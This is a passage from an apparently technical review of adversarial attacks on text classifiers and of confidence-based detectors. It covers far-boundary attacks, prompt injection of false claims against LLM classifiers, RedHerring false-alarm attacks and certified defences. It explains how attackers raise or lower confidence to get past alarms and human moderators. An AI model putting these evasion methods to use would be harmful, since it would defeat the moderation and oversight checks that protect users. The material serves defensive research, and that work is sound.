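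Each page also contained a comment from an outsider. The comment was harmless in the clean version, stated a false conclusion in the second (for example, that A > B), and gave false evidence in the third (for example, that A stood for −2 and B for −3).

| Model | Clean: calibration error | Clean: confidence | False conclusion: accuracy / confidence | False evidence: accuracy / confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
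| Jev 1.13 | 2.2% | 93.0% | 36.8% / 83.4% | 36.6% / 76.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | 1.7% | 95.4% | 80.5% / 86.5% | 27.2% / 79.9% |
| Luna Decisions | 3.4% | 76.6% | 33.8% / 79.4% | 45.0% / 54.8% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 3.3% | 90.4% | 43.0% / 89.3% | 40.4% / 79.0% |

All four models were very well calibrated on clean pages, but none stayed very well calibrated on both kinds of manipulated page. On pages with false evidence, Jev 1.13 was right 36.6% of the time, with a mean confidence of 76.0%. Luna Decisions became slightly more confident when the comment stated a false conclusion.

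These results don't carry over directly to misspellings and synonyms, because a false claim adds a statement that a careless reader might also believe. Li, Wu and colleagues also fixed each false comment in advance rather than searching for one, so the stopping rule that probably lowers confidence under PWWS or BERT-Attack did not apply.

Still, confidence fell in most cases, and the published counts for Jev 1.13 are detailed enough to show what an alarm triggered by low confidence would have caught. In the table, every clean page with confidence below the threshold is a false alarm, and the only manipulated pages counted are those on which the model chose wrongly.

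| Threshold | Clean pages flagged | Wrong choices flagged, false conclusion | Wrong choices flagged, false evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 95% | 24% | 49% | 65% |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an AUROC of roughly 62% for false conclusions and 71% for false evidence. Two thresholds are too few for a precise estimate, but the alarm is clearly weak. It would miss about a third of the successful false-evidence attacks even when it flags a quarter of the clean pages.

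Confidence was even worse at separating right choices from wrong ones among the manipulated pages. With false evidence, 84% of the choices made with at least 80% confidence were wrong, as were 91% of those made with at least 95% confidence. Raising the threshold removed a larger share of the correct choices than of the wrong ones. T5 had the same problem on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool a model.

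Instructing the models to ignore outside comments made the attacks much less successful in this experiment. For Jev 1.13, the success rate fell from 62% to 10%. A moderation filter can't use that instruction, because the outside comment is the text it has to label.

Letting the model reason briefly worked better still. On a subset of 48 tasks, with an instruction to weigh the comment cautiously, Luna Decisions was right on 38.5% of the manipulated pages. GPT-6 Luna, which has the same base model, was right on 95.8% after writing fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning on average, though mean response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds. However, reasoning may make the label's token probability less useful for detecting adversarial text. Once the model has written "so this comment is harmless", the probability of the token for "benign" is likely to be close to 100%, even if the reasoning was unsound.

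## Attackers who target the confidence score

Most attack programs stop as soon as the label changes, which tends to leave the classifier unsure. An adaptive attacker, who knows how the detector works and designs the attack to get past it, can keep changing the text until the classifier is confident in the wrong label and the detector raises no alarm. The attacker can also lower the classifier's confidence in a correct label to cause a false alarm.

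### Far-boundary examples

Yin and colleagues tested the first approach with what they call far-boundary examples. These meet the usual conditions for an adversarial example, plus the condition that the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of at least $\epsilon$:

$$p\big(f(x^*) \mid x^*\big) \geq \epsilon$$

The attack program searches as before but continues until the classifier's confidence in a wrong label reaches $\epsilon$. Yin and colleagues chose $\epsilon$ so that the adversarial examples had about the same average confidence as clean text, which closes the confidence gap almost by design. They used 0.9 for short film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and Yelp reviews, and 0.7 for SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with three possible labels.

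They attacked BERT classifiers with TextFooler, BAE, TextBugger and a misspelling attack they call Pruthi, after its first author. In each table cell, the first number is the AUROC of plain confidence and the second is its detection rate at a false positive rate of 10%, both in percent.

| Attack | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 88.0 / 64.0 | 97.5 / 95.2 | 90.6 / 73.9 | 83.6 / 56.7 |
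| TextFooler, far-boundary | 81.9 / 31.2 | 91.5 / 82.0 | 87.1 / 66.0 | 75.1 / 26.8 |
| BAE | 79.0 / 45.1 | 96.0 / 96.0 | 89.5 / 68.3 | 71.4 / 41.4 |
| BAE, far-boundary | 70.4 / 12.8 | 91.2 / 79.2 | 88.3 / 69.1 | 62.6 / 18.3 |
| Pruthi | 82.6 / 53.2 | 91.5 / 75.7 | 88.7 / 65.4 | 69.2 / 22.5 |
| Pruthi, far-boundary | 73.8 / 31.1 | 84.5 / 49.4 | 85.4 / 51.5 | 64.5 / 10.2 |
| TextBugger | 90.5 / 72.3 | 97.3 / 95.6 | 89.8 / 70.4 | 89.0 / 66.4 |
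| TextBugger, far-boundary | 83.0 / 34.8 | 91.2 / 81.1 | 88.4 / 70.0 | 81.5 / 34.7 |

Averaged over the 16 combinations, the AUROC falls only from 87% to 81%, but the detection rate falls from 66% to 47%. On SST-2, the detection rate falls from 59% to 27%. Against the Pruthi attack on SNLI, the detector detects 10.2% of the far-boundary examples, which is no better than flagging texts at random.

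The AUROC can stay high even when clean and adversarial texts have about the same average confidence. Suppose a classifier has 99% confidence on eight clean texts, 60% on a ninth and 52% on a tenth, and 91% on every adversarial example. The clean text has the higher confidence in 80% of pairs, so the AUROC is 80%, although the clean average is slightly lower than the adversarial one. But if the operator accepts only one false alarm in ten clean texts, the threshold can't go above 60%, and the detector misses every attack. Because the few uncertain clean texts limit the threshold, far-boundary examples only need higher confidence than those texts to avoid detection.

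This probably also explains the differences between datasets. The Yelp classifier was the most accurate of the four, at 96.3%, so it should have had few uncertain clean texts. Its average detection rate fell by only five points. The gap between ranking and detection was widest for a RoBERTa classifier of news topics. When TextBugger continued past the boundary, the AUROC of plain confidence fell from 96.8% to 87.6%, but the detection rate fell from 91.4% to 29.8%.

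Yin and colleagues overstate the problem when they report that existing detectors do worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples. They compare F1 scores with a guessing value of 50%, but random flagging at a false positive rate of 10% would have an F1 score of only 17% on a balanced test set. The two detectors in that comparison did badly on SST-2 but better than chance, with F1 scores between 26% and 45% and AUROCs of 73% to 82%.

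Their results also compare the more elaborate detectors directly with plain confidence, which the studies that introduced those detectors did not do. Against the ordinary attacks on BERT, plain confidence had a higher AUROC than Yoo and colleagues' density estimation in 11 of 16 cases, usually by about a point. Density estimation was no safer once the search continued. Its detection rate for TextFooler on Yelp fell from 72.0% to 31.5%, a much larger drop than plain confidence had. FGWS, which is based on rare words, was the exception, catching 62.9% of the ordinary TextFooler examples on SST-2 and 61.8% of the far-boundary ones.

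### Whether the extra edits spoil the text

Raising the confidence would be of little use to the attacker if the text no longer made sense. Yin and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well the edits preserved meaning, using 50 examples from each of three attacks. On SST-2, the average was 3.96 for ordinary adversarial examples and 3.90 for far-boundary ones. On Yelp, the averages were 4.11 and 4.08. A grammar checker found only slightly more errors in the far-boundary versions.

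The extra damage is small, though the ordinary SST-2 examples were already below the score of 4 that Morris and colleagues required. Sometimes the program needs no extra edits. In the story about a video game award, replacing "Game" with "play" gave the wrong label 90% confidence, while the ordinary attack had replaced a different word and reached 57%. In the story about Cisco, the program needed three replacements instead of one to reach 95%, and one of them changed "five years" to "five decades", which keeps the topic but misinforms the reader.

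### ADDMU

Yin and colleagues designed ADDMU (adversary detection with data and model uncertainty) to detect far-boundary examples. They reasoned that small disturbances can change a classifier's answer even when it is confident in a wrong label, so ADDMU disturbs both the classifier and the text.

To disturb the classifier, it uses dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some of the network's internal values. Classifiers normally run without dropout after training, but ADDMU leaves it on and runs the same text ten times. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of label $i$ in run $j$, and $\bar{p}_i$ is the average over the $N_m$ runs, the model uncertainty for $K$ labels is

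$$\text{MU}(x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{N_m} \sum_{j=1}^{N_m} (p_{ij} - \bar{p}_i)^2$$

To disturb the text, ADDMU masks random tokens, producing copies $x_1, \dots, x_{N_d}$, and measures how much probability the original prediction $y$ loses on average:

$$\text{DU}(x) = \frac{1}{N_d} \sum_{j=1}^{N_d} \big(1 - p_y(x_j)\big)$$

For reviews and news it makes 100 copies, with between 10% and 40% of the tokens masked.

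The two uncertainties have different scales, so ADDMU converts each to a p-value, the share of clean texts that are at least as uncertain. It then combines the p-values by Fisher's method, which uses their product. If 10% of clean texts have at least as much model uncertainty as the new text, and 2% have at least as much data uncertainty, the product is 0.002 and the combined p-value is 1.4%. Fisher's method assumes that the two uncertainties are independent on clean text, which is doubtful because both are measured on the same classifier. This matters little here because detection depends only on the order of the combined values.

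The table shows detection rates at a false positive rate of 10%, averaged over the four attacks on BERT.

| Dataset | Plain confidence, ordinary | Plain confidence, far-boundary | ADDMU, ordinary | ADDMU, far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 58.7% | 27.5% | 60.6% | 55.0% |
| AG News | 90.6% | 72.9% | 97.8% | 89.0% |
| Yelp | 69.5% | 64.2% | 75.2% | 73.2% |
| SNLI | 46.8% | 22.5% | 60.5% | 46.1% |

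ADDMU improves detection modestly against ordinary attacks and greatly against far-boundary examples, especially on SST-2 and SNLI. Its results still vary, and its detection rate against TextBugger on SST-2 fell from 73.3% to 50.5% when the attack kept searching. ADDMU also needs at least 110 extra runs of the classifier for each review or news text, and Yin and colleagues used attacked texts to tune its settings.

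The far-boundary attack targets plain confidence, so it doesn't show how ADDMU would cope with an attack aimed at ADDMU itself. Yin and colleagues didn't test this, and no later study appears to have done so. Work on images gives reason to doubt that ADDMU would hold up. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, note that uncertainty was an early signal for detecting adversarial images, and that attackers who knew about it bypassed it. According to Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, a later attack on image classifiers also defeated confidence computed with dropout, one of ADDMU's two components.

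*Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) offers a counterargument. It introduces a detector that masks words and uses a language model to fill them in again. To fool both the classifier and this detector, an attacker needs a text that gets the wrong label but that the language model scores as normal. These aims conflict, so the attack should become harder or fail. How much they conflict depends on how well the language model recognizes normal text, and BAE and BERT-Attack already choose words to which such a model assigns a high probability.

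### When the classifier is a large language model

Yao and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on current language models that sort news articles into four topics. The attacker uses prompt injection, adding text to an article to push the model toward a wrong topic. In their main test of the alarm, they used three commercially served models and 100 clean articles to set a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of clean articles.

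| Added text | Successful attacks | AUROC of confidence | Successful attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about the topic | 21% to 60% | 80% to 91% | 51% to 70% |
| The same, presented as certain | 99% to 100% | 70% to 79% | 99% to 100% |

The alarm missed more than half of the successful attacks even when the attacker ignored confidence, and nearly all of them when the added text asserted certainty. The range for the simpler text is imprecise because the threshold depends on a few low-confidence articles. The AUROC never fell below 70% despite these misses, for the same reason as in the example with ten clean texts. The models' confidence was close to 100% on most clean articles, but the threshold had to be set among the lowest-confidence ones, at 62% to 70%.

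For this attacker, the text that raised confidence also succeeded more often. Checking the answer with a second model didn't help, because the second model chose the same wrong topic in at least 99% of cases. On a smaller model with public weights, Yao and colleagues found attack text by automated search. The successful attacks usually had higher confidence than the clean articles (an AUROC of 20%), so a low-confidence alarm would have tended to flag the clean articles first.

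### False alarms on purpose

An attacker can also try to make a detector useless by causing too many false alarms. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) considers a website where a detector checks every post that the classifier has let through, and human moderators review the posts it flags. RedHerring edits a harmless-looking post so that the detector reports an attack while the classifier's label stays correct. The moderators find nothing wrong and may start to distrust the detector. If the company eventually switches it off, ordinary attacks become easier.

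Rusert tested RedHerring against three detectors: FGWS, the logit-variation detector that deletes words one at a time, and UAPAD, which adds a fixed disturbance to the classifier's input and reports an attack if the label changes. The texts came from four datasets of news and film reviews. All of them counted as unattacked, so detection accuracy is the share that the detector did not flag. RedHerring lowered it by 20 to 71 points, depending on the detector and dataset. The average drop was 62 points for FGWS and 39 for each of the other two. For one news classifier, FGWS flagged 18% of the texts before the edits and 69% afterwards. The classifiers themselves became slightly more accurate, because RedHerring rejects edits that would make the label wrong.

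Short texts were more vulnerable because one added word changes them more. Training the logit-variation detector on RedHerring texts helped little. In three tests on short film reviews, its accuracy under a new attack rose by five to nine percentage points and stayed below 17%.

Calling these alarms false is debatable, because someone did tamper with the texts, but they are false in the sense that matters to a moderator, who has nothing to correct. In a small study, three people saw each of 120 texts with both machine verdicts and judged whether an attack had taken place. Their majority agreed with the detector on 87% of unattacked texts, 67% of texts edited by PWWS and 41% of those edited by RedHerring. The study did not test whether moderators would give up on a detector after weeks of such alarms.

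Rusert's remedy is to ignore the detector's alarm when the classifier's confidence is above a threshold. With a threshold of about 90%, the accuracy of FGWS on RedHerring's news texts rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, while its detection of PWWS attacks fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. The check works because PWWS tends to leave the classifier with low confidence, while RedHerring targets only the detector, so the classifier often still gives the correct label with high confidence.

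Far-boundary examples would defeat this remedy. Yin and colleagues' examples on the same news dataset were all built to have at least 90% confidence, so the check would cancel nearly every alarm they set off, including correct ones. Rusert didn't test this combination. Adding the check reduces false alarms, but it lets an attacker who can raise confidence suppress the other detector's alarms too.

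### Moving confidence without changing the label

RedHerring targets separate detectors. To cause false alarms in a plain confidence detector, an attacker has to lower the classifier's confidence without changing its label. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) studied four attacks that change an image classifier's confidence but not its label. One lowers confidence, one raises it, one does whichever is more misleading for the given image, and one moves it to a random value.

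On a common test set of small photographs in 100 categories, one network was right 88.1% of the time, with an average confidence of 91.6%. The first attack lowered the average confidence to 46.5%, and the second raised it to 99.6%, without changing the network's predicted labels. Lowering it took a median of 43 queries per image. A detector based on confidence would flag many inputs from the first attack as adversarial and rate those from the second as unusually trustworthy.

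The second form matters for moderation because classifiers make mistakes even when no one is attacking them. If a filter already labels an abusive comment "not toxic" with 60% confidence, an attacker would only need to raise the confidence, not change the label, to keep the comment away from human reviewers.

Lowering the same network's confidence from about 90% by at least ten points took an average of 8.5 queries, while raising it by almost ten points took 36.5. Part of this difference comes from the percentage scale. Moving from 90% to 99% changes the log-odds by 2.4, but moving from 90% to 78%, the average that the lowering attack reached, changes them by only 0.9. Even so, the difference suggests that causing false alarms takes fewer queries than causing missed attacks.

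Detectors designed for ordinary adversarial images also had trouble with these attacks. One detector separated ordinary attacks from clean images with an AUROC of 100%, but its AUROC was 70.5% for attacks that lowered confidence and 52.3% for attacks that raised it. An attack that doesn't change the label can succeed with smaller changes inside the network, so there is less to detect.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues attacked models that answer questions about pictures. They edited only the picture and required every word of the answer to stay the same. They tested seven confidence measures on 12 combinations of model and dataset, for a total of 84 cases. An attacker who knew which answers were correct could lower confidence in those and raise it in the wrong ones. In 83 of the 84 cases, wrong answers then tended to have higher confidence than correct ones. A separate model that judged the answers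 resisted the attack only when the attacker had no access to it.

These are worst cases, in which the attacker has full access to the model and can slightly adjust every pixel of an image. An attacker can make far fewer unobtrusive edits to text. The nearest evidence for text comes from Obadinma and Zhu, whose attacks lowered language models' average stated confidence by up to 30%. Lowering confidence is easier than raising it, and their attacks often changed the answer as well.

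### Extreme confidence as a false defence

Attack programs such as PWWS use the classifier's confidence to guide their search, so a defender might try to disrupt them by making the classifier almost certain of every prediction. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that this seems to work very well. They divided the logits of a classifier of short film reviews by a very small temperature, which raised its average confidence on clean text from 97.08% to 99.98%. This changed none of the classifier's predicted labels, so every adversarial example that fooled the original classifier also fooled the new one. The table shows how many reviews the classifier labelled correctly under four attacks.

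| Version of the classifier | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Extremely confident | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Extremely confident, attacker recalibrates first | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |

The attacks did so much worse in the second row because the program changes a word and checks for a drop in confidence, but the confidence barely changes. Raina and colleagues describe the remaining signal as too noisy to guide the search. With two labels, rescaling preserves the order of the confidence scores, so much of the problem is probably rounding, which can turn different scores into ties at exactly 100%.

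The protection fails when the attacker can see the logits. The attacker can convert them to sensibly scaled probabilities, use these to search for adversarial text, and submit the result to the classifier, which is as vulnerable as it was without the protection.

Developers can also create this illusion by accident. One method of adversarial training seemed to raise accuracy under PWWS to 61.1%, but it had also pushed the average confidence to 99.97%. After recalibration, accuracy under the same attack was 23.1%. Raina and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating every classifier before measuring how well it withstands attacks. (They also found a smaller gain that survived recalibration. Training with a very high temperature raised accuracy under PWWS from 21.4% to 31.5%.)

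Extreme confidence would also undermine a confidence detector. The original classifier's confidence averaged 97.1% on clean reviews and 86.0% on successful PWWS attacks, a gap of 11 points. In the extremely confident version, the gap was 0.03 points. Here too, rounding could turn most values into ties.

### What the attacker pays

Attacks are harder when they must also make the classifier confident in the wrong label, but often not by much. With TextFooler, Yin and colleagues' far-boundary search, which requires this confidence, needed only 4% to 19% more queries than the ordinary search. Its success rate on SST-2 was 94.8%, compared with 95.1% for the ordinary search. The success rate fell more for attacks with fewer edits to choose from. On SNLI, it fell from 64.0% to 51.3% for BAE and from 74.4% to 50.9% for the Pruthi attack.

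An attacker cares about the share of texts that both get the wrong label and pass the detector. This is the success rate multiplied by the share of successful attacks that the detector misses. The table gives this share for plain confidence at a false positive rate of 10%, first for the ordinary attack and then for the far-boundary attack.

| Attack | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
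| TextFooler | 34.2% → 65.2% | 3.9% → 13.9% | 24.5% → 31.9% | 41.9% → 66.9% |
| BAE | 32.3% → 45.5% | 0.6% → 2.0% | 17.0% → 15.1% | 37.5% → 41.9% |
| Pruthi | 16.8% → 18.8% | 2.7% → 3.7% | 4.0% → 4.4% | 57.7% → 45.7% |

Continuing the search gets more attacks past the detector in ten of the 12 cases, and for TextFooler on SST-2 it nearly doubles the share that gets through. In the other two cases, the attacker loses more successes by continuing than the higher confidence saves from detection. On AG News, the detector still stops most of TextFooler's successful attacks, even when the program aims for 90% confidence. An attacker who aimed higher would presumably get past the detector more often, but more searches would fail.

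These attacks all used the classifier's probabilities. An attacker who gets only a label can't check whether the confidence is high enough yet. A similar problem arises with watermark detectors, which look for a hidden statistical mark in AI-written text. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) considers attackers who see only a yes-or-no verdict and want to be safely past the threshold. They can only keep editing for some time after the verdict changes. The extra edits raised their success, but each was a guess that could damage the text.

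Publishing probabilities lets attackers succeed with few queries. In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) attacked seven models that return a probability for each permitted answer. A successful attack took a median of 17 to 72 queries, depending on the model, which is too few for most query limits to prevent. Raina and colleagues point out that an attacker can recalibrate a copy of a service's output using only ordinary clean texts, which look innocent, whereas tuning the temperature directly for attack success requires sending many similar texts, which the service could notice and block.

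Withholding scores is still an incomplete defence. UAPAD returns only a verdict, but Rusert got around this by approximating a score from the classifier's output. RedHerring then lowered UAPAD's accuracy by as much as that of the logit-variation detector, which does return a score. If a filter holds flagged posts for review, anyone who notices the delay can also tell that a post was flagged. Yao and colleagues got nearly every attack past the alarm using text written by hand without querying the models, so hiding the probabilities would not have stopped it.

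## What a confidence detector can guarantee

The alarm that Yao and colleagues tested missed most of the successful attacks but flagged only 4% of new clean articles, within its 5% limit. A theorem about clean texts explains why the limit held. The theorem does not cover missed attacks, and a guarantee about those would need a different and much more demanding kind of proof.

### A limit on false alarms

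Suppose an operator records the classifier's confidence on 999 clean texts, called the calibration set. The detector flags any new text whose confidence is below the 50th lowest of these values. The probability that it flags a new clean text is then at most 5%.

The proof uses only the new text's rank by confidence among all 1,000 texts, counted from the lowest, with ties broken at random. If the new text comes from the same source as the 999 calibration texts, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 5% chance of ranking 50 or lower. The detector raises an alarm only when the new text's confidence is below the 50th lowest calibration value. At most 49 calibration texts can then rank below it, so its rank must be 50 or lower. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%. Ties can only make false alarms rarer, because a text that ties with the 50th value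 raises no alarm.

With $n$ calibration texts and a threshold at the $k$-th lowest confidence, the same argument gives

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \leq \frac{k}{n+1}$$

With 100 calibration texts, the operator can use the fifth lowest value, which limits the probability of a false alarm to 5/101, or 4.95%. With fewer than 19, even the lowest value gives a limit above 5%. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) adds that when there are no ties, the probability can't be much below the target either. Kalita and Singh, who use the same argument for images, point out that their calibration set needs no labels. The operator here doesn't need them either, but does need to know that nobody has attacked the calibration texts.

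The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Any particular set may give a threshold that is slightly too high, which raises the false positive rate for every new text. If the texts are independent draws, the actual false positive rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points with 999 calibration texts and 2.1 with 100. An operator who wants to be 95% sure that the rate is at most 5% could use the 39th lowest of the 999 values instead of the 50th. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves limits of this stronger kind, including one that holds at every threshold at once.

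### When the limit fails

The proof assumes that the 1,000 texts are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but a change of topic breaks it. For example, a cooking forum might set its threshold in a quiet month, before an election starts users arguing about politics in words that were rare in the classifier's training data. If 15% of the new comments have confidence below the old threshold, the detector will flag 15% of them. New slang or a new group of users can have the same effect. The operator can recalibrate on recent comments, but has to be fairly sure that they are clean.

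Calibrating on the classifier's own training texts also breaks the assumption. A classifier is usually more confident about texts it was trained on, so the threshold would be too high and the detector would flag too many new texts.

Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies to all clean texts together, not to each group of users. For example, if 90% of users write in their first language, and the detector flags 3% of their clean comments and 23% of everyone else's, the overall rate is 5%. A separate threshold for each group would fix this if the operator can tell the groups apart and has enough calibration texts from each. If attacks are rare, most alarms can still be false even though the detector flags only 5% of clean texts.

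### What guaranteed detection would need

The rank argument also works for attacks, in a narrow sense. An operator could run PWWS until it had succeeded 999 times and set the threshold at the 900th lowest confidence. If there were no ties, and the classifier and the source of the texts stayed the same, the detector would have a 90% chance of catching the next PWWS success. But an attacker can use another program or search for a text that passes this threshold. Such a text isn't exchangeable with the 999, so the 90% rate doesn't apply to it.

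A guarantee against attackers therefore has to cover every edit they are allowed to make. Let $x$ be the original text, $y$ its correct label and $A(x)$ the set of allowed edited versions. If $f$ is the classifier, $s$ its confidence and $\tau$ the threshold, the condition is

$$f(x') = y \quad \text{or} \quad s(x') < \tau \qquad \text{for every } x' \in A(x)$$

The guarantee holds only if, whenever an allowed edit produces a wrong label, the classifier's confidence in that label is below the threshold. A single far-boundary example at or above the threshold breaks the guarantee.

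With two labels, this guarantee is easier to meet than ordinary robustness. If the threshold is 90%, the probability of "toxic" only has to stay above 10% under every edit. Without a detector, it would have to stay above 50%. But the detector falsely flags every clean text on which the classifier's confidence is below 90%.

Checking every possible edit is rarely feasible. If a comment has 20 replaceable words with five synonyms each, there are about 3.2 million ways to replace up to four of them. An attack program tries perhaps a few hundred, and if all of those fail, an untested one might still succeed. Even when only one character can be edited, there can be many versions to check. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) reports up to 85,686 for a single news text.

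A proof can take the place of this search if each edit has a limited effect on the classifier. Suppose that no single edit can change the difference between two logits by more than $G$. Before the attack, the correct label is ahead by some margin $m > 0$. After $r$ edits, a wrong label can be ahead by at most

$$rG - m < rG$$

A detector that flags every text whose top label leads by less than $rG$ will therefore catch every successful attack of up to $r$ edits, however the attacker found it. If $G$ is 0.5 and the attacker can make up to four edits, the wrong label's lead is below 2. With two labels, that means a confidence below 88.1%, so a detector that flags every text below that confidence would catch all of these attacks.

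Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, prove a result of this kind for images, using the distance the pixels move instead of the number of edits. They tested the detector on a network designed so that $G$ is known exactly. It caught every successful attack, as the proof guarantees, but its false alarms rose quickly with the distance the guarantee covered.

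| Distance covered | Attacks caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 95.0% |

No useful value of $G$ is known for ordinary networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one for each image. On a standard network for small photographs, the detector rejected every attack in the tests, but the proof guaranteed this for only 62% to 82% of them.

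### From robust detection to robust classification

Tramèr proves that any detector with the same guarantee, even one that needs much less computation, would also solve much of the seemingly harder problem of labelling attacked inputs correctly. Given a detector that is robust on a text within distance $\epsilon$ (it labels the unedited text correctly and accepts no edited version with a wrong label), he constructs a classifier that is robust on the same text within distance $\epsilon/2$, although the classifier is extremely slow.

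Take word substitutions, and let the distance between two texts of equal length be the number of positions where their words differ. Suppose a detector is robust on the text $x$ to four substitutions, and an attacker makes two, which gives $\hat{x}$. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it accepts the text, output its label.
2. If it rejects the text, search through all texts within two substitutions of $\hat{x}$ until the detector accepts one, and output the label of that text.

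If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is only two substitutions from $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search is certain to find a text that the detector accepts, because the original $x$ is accepted and is within two substitutions of $\hat{x}$. The search may find a different accepted text first, but that text is at most two substitutions from $\hat{x}$, and so at most four from $x$, which means its label must also be correct. A detector that withstands four substitutions can therefore be used to build a classifier that withstands two. The general proof is the same, with $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon/2$ in place of four and two. Tramèr compares it to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

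This classifier would be impractical to run because a 50-word text has about 1.1 trillion variants within two word substitutions, given a vocabulary of 30,000 words.

The step from "two and two" to "at most four" uses the triangle inequality, so the proof needs a true distance. The number of substitutions is one, and so is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes. A rule such as "keeps the meaning" is not a true distance, because two small changes of meaning can add up to a large one. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to definitions of adversarial text that depend on readers' judgement.

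The conversion also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust to two substitutions, a slow detector can reject every text that has a differently labelled text within two substitutions. Suppose the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, which is four substitutions from $x$. Some text $z$ is two substitutions from each. It has the same label as $\hat{x}$, because the detector accepted $\hat{x}$, and as $x$, because the classifier is robust at $x$. So $\hat{x}$ has the correct label. This direction lowers accuracy on clean text, because the detector also rejects every clean text on which the classifier isn't robust.

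### A plausibility test for published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors of adversarial images. Where a paper reported error rates, he subtracted the classifier's own errors, the false alarms and the missed attacks from 100% to get a minimum robust accuracy. One detector for small photographs had a classification error of 5%, flagged at most 20% of clean images and missed at most 19% of attacks within a distance of 4, so its robust accuracy was at least 56%. By the theorem, this implies that a classifier exists with a robust accuracy of at least 56% within a distance of 2, where the best classifier he knew of reached 10%. Of the 14 detectors, 12 implied a classifier far better than the best available.

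This doesn't prove that the 12 results were wrong. The theorem turns a good detector into a good classifier, but it doesn't rule out good classifiers, and human vision suggests that they are possible. The classifiers in the comparison were also only the best of their time, and all of them were fast enough to use. Tramèr is suspicious partly because the robustness of classifiers seems to be limited by the amount of training data, not by computing time. His construction uses a lot of computing time but no extra data, so it would be surprising if it beat everything else. A more ordinary possible explanation is that most of the papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and later attacks broke several of the detectors.

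The same arithmetic applies to text. On long film reviews, Yoo and colleagues' density estimation caught 87.8% of PWWS attacks with a false positive rate of 10%, and the classifier mislabelled about 8% of clean reviews. If that detection rate held for every set of substitutions of the same size, robust accuracy would be at least 70%, and a classifier would exist with the same robust accuracy against half as many substitutions. But the rate was measured only on texts that PWWS produced, so it doesn't establish either result. An AUROC alone isn't enough for the calculation, which needs a detection rate and a false positive rate.

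Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof, show the factor of two. Tramèr compared a certified image classifier with a certified detector that covered changes twice as large. Their robust accuracies were close, at 39% for the classifier and 37% for the detector.

### Certified defences for text

Most certified defences for text use *randomized smoothing*, which runs the classifier on many random variations of a text and outputs the most common label. An attacker can change the result only by changing enough of these labels.

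The RanMASK method makes its variations by hiding random words. Suppose each copy of a 50-word comment hides 45 words, and an attacker replaces two words. Both replacements are hidden in 81% of the possible copies, so those copies are identical to copies of the original comment. The attack can change at most the other 19% of the votes. If "toxic" had 80% of the votes before the attack, it keeps at least 61%, so the label can't change. According to *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), the general condition for text classifiers is that the correct label keeps a probability of at least 50% under every allowed edit. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models and replaces the hidden words with words of similar meaning.

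RanMASK's guarantee covers substitutions only. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) delete random tokens instead, which also covers insertions and deletions, because an inserted word is missing from many of the shortened copies. Their method deletes a larger share of longer texts, since a long review usually remains recognizable when most of it is gone. They tested it with a RoBERTa classifier on film reviews, business reviews, spam and unreliable news. Accuracy on unedited texts was at most two points lower than with earlier smoothing methods, and the average number of edits covered rose by more than 50%. In the best case, the median number of edited texts covered was 10³⁰ times as large, which corresponds to roughly five more edits, because each further substitution multiplies the number of possible texts by a few million.

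Smoothing takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues ran the classifier on 1,000 copies of each text to predict a label and on 4,000 to certify it. Because the votes come from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen high probability.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues train a classifier in which one character edit can change the difference between two scores by at most a known amount, as in the proof with $G$ above. Dividing the top label's lead by that amount gives the number of edits that are certain not to change the label. This takes a single run of the classifier and no sampling. The table shows the version with the best results at two edits. The fake-news figures come from only 50 articles.

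| Texts | Clean accuracy | Correct and certified, one edit | Correct and certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.8% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| Short film reviews | 69.7% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Long film reviews | 69.6% | 28.7% | 6.8% |
| Fake news | 98.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

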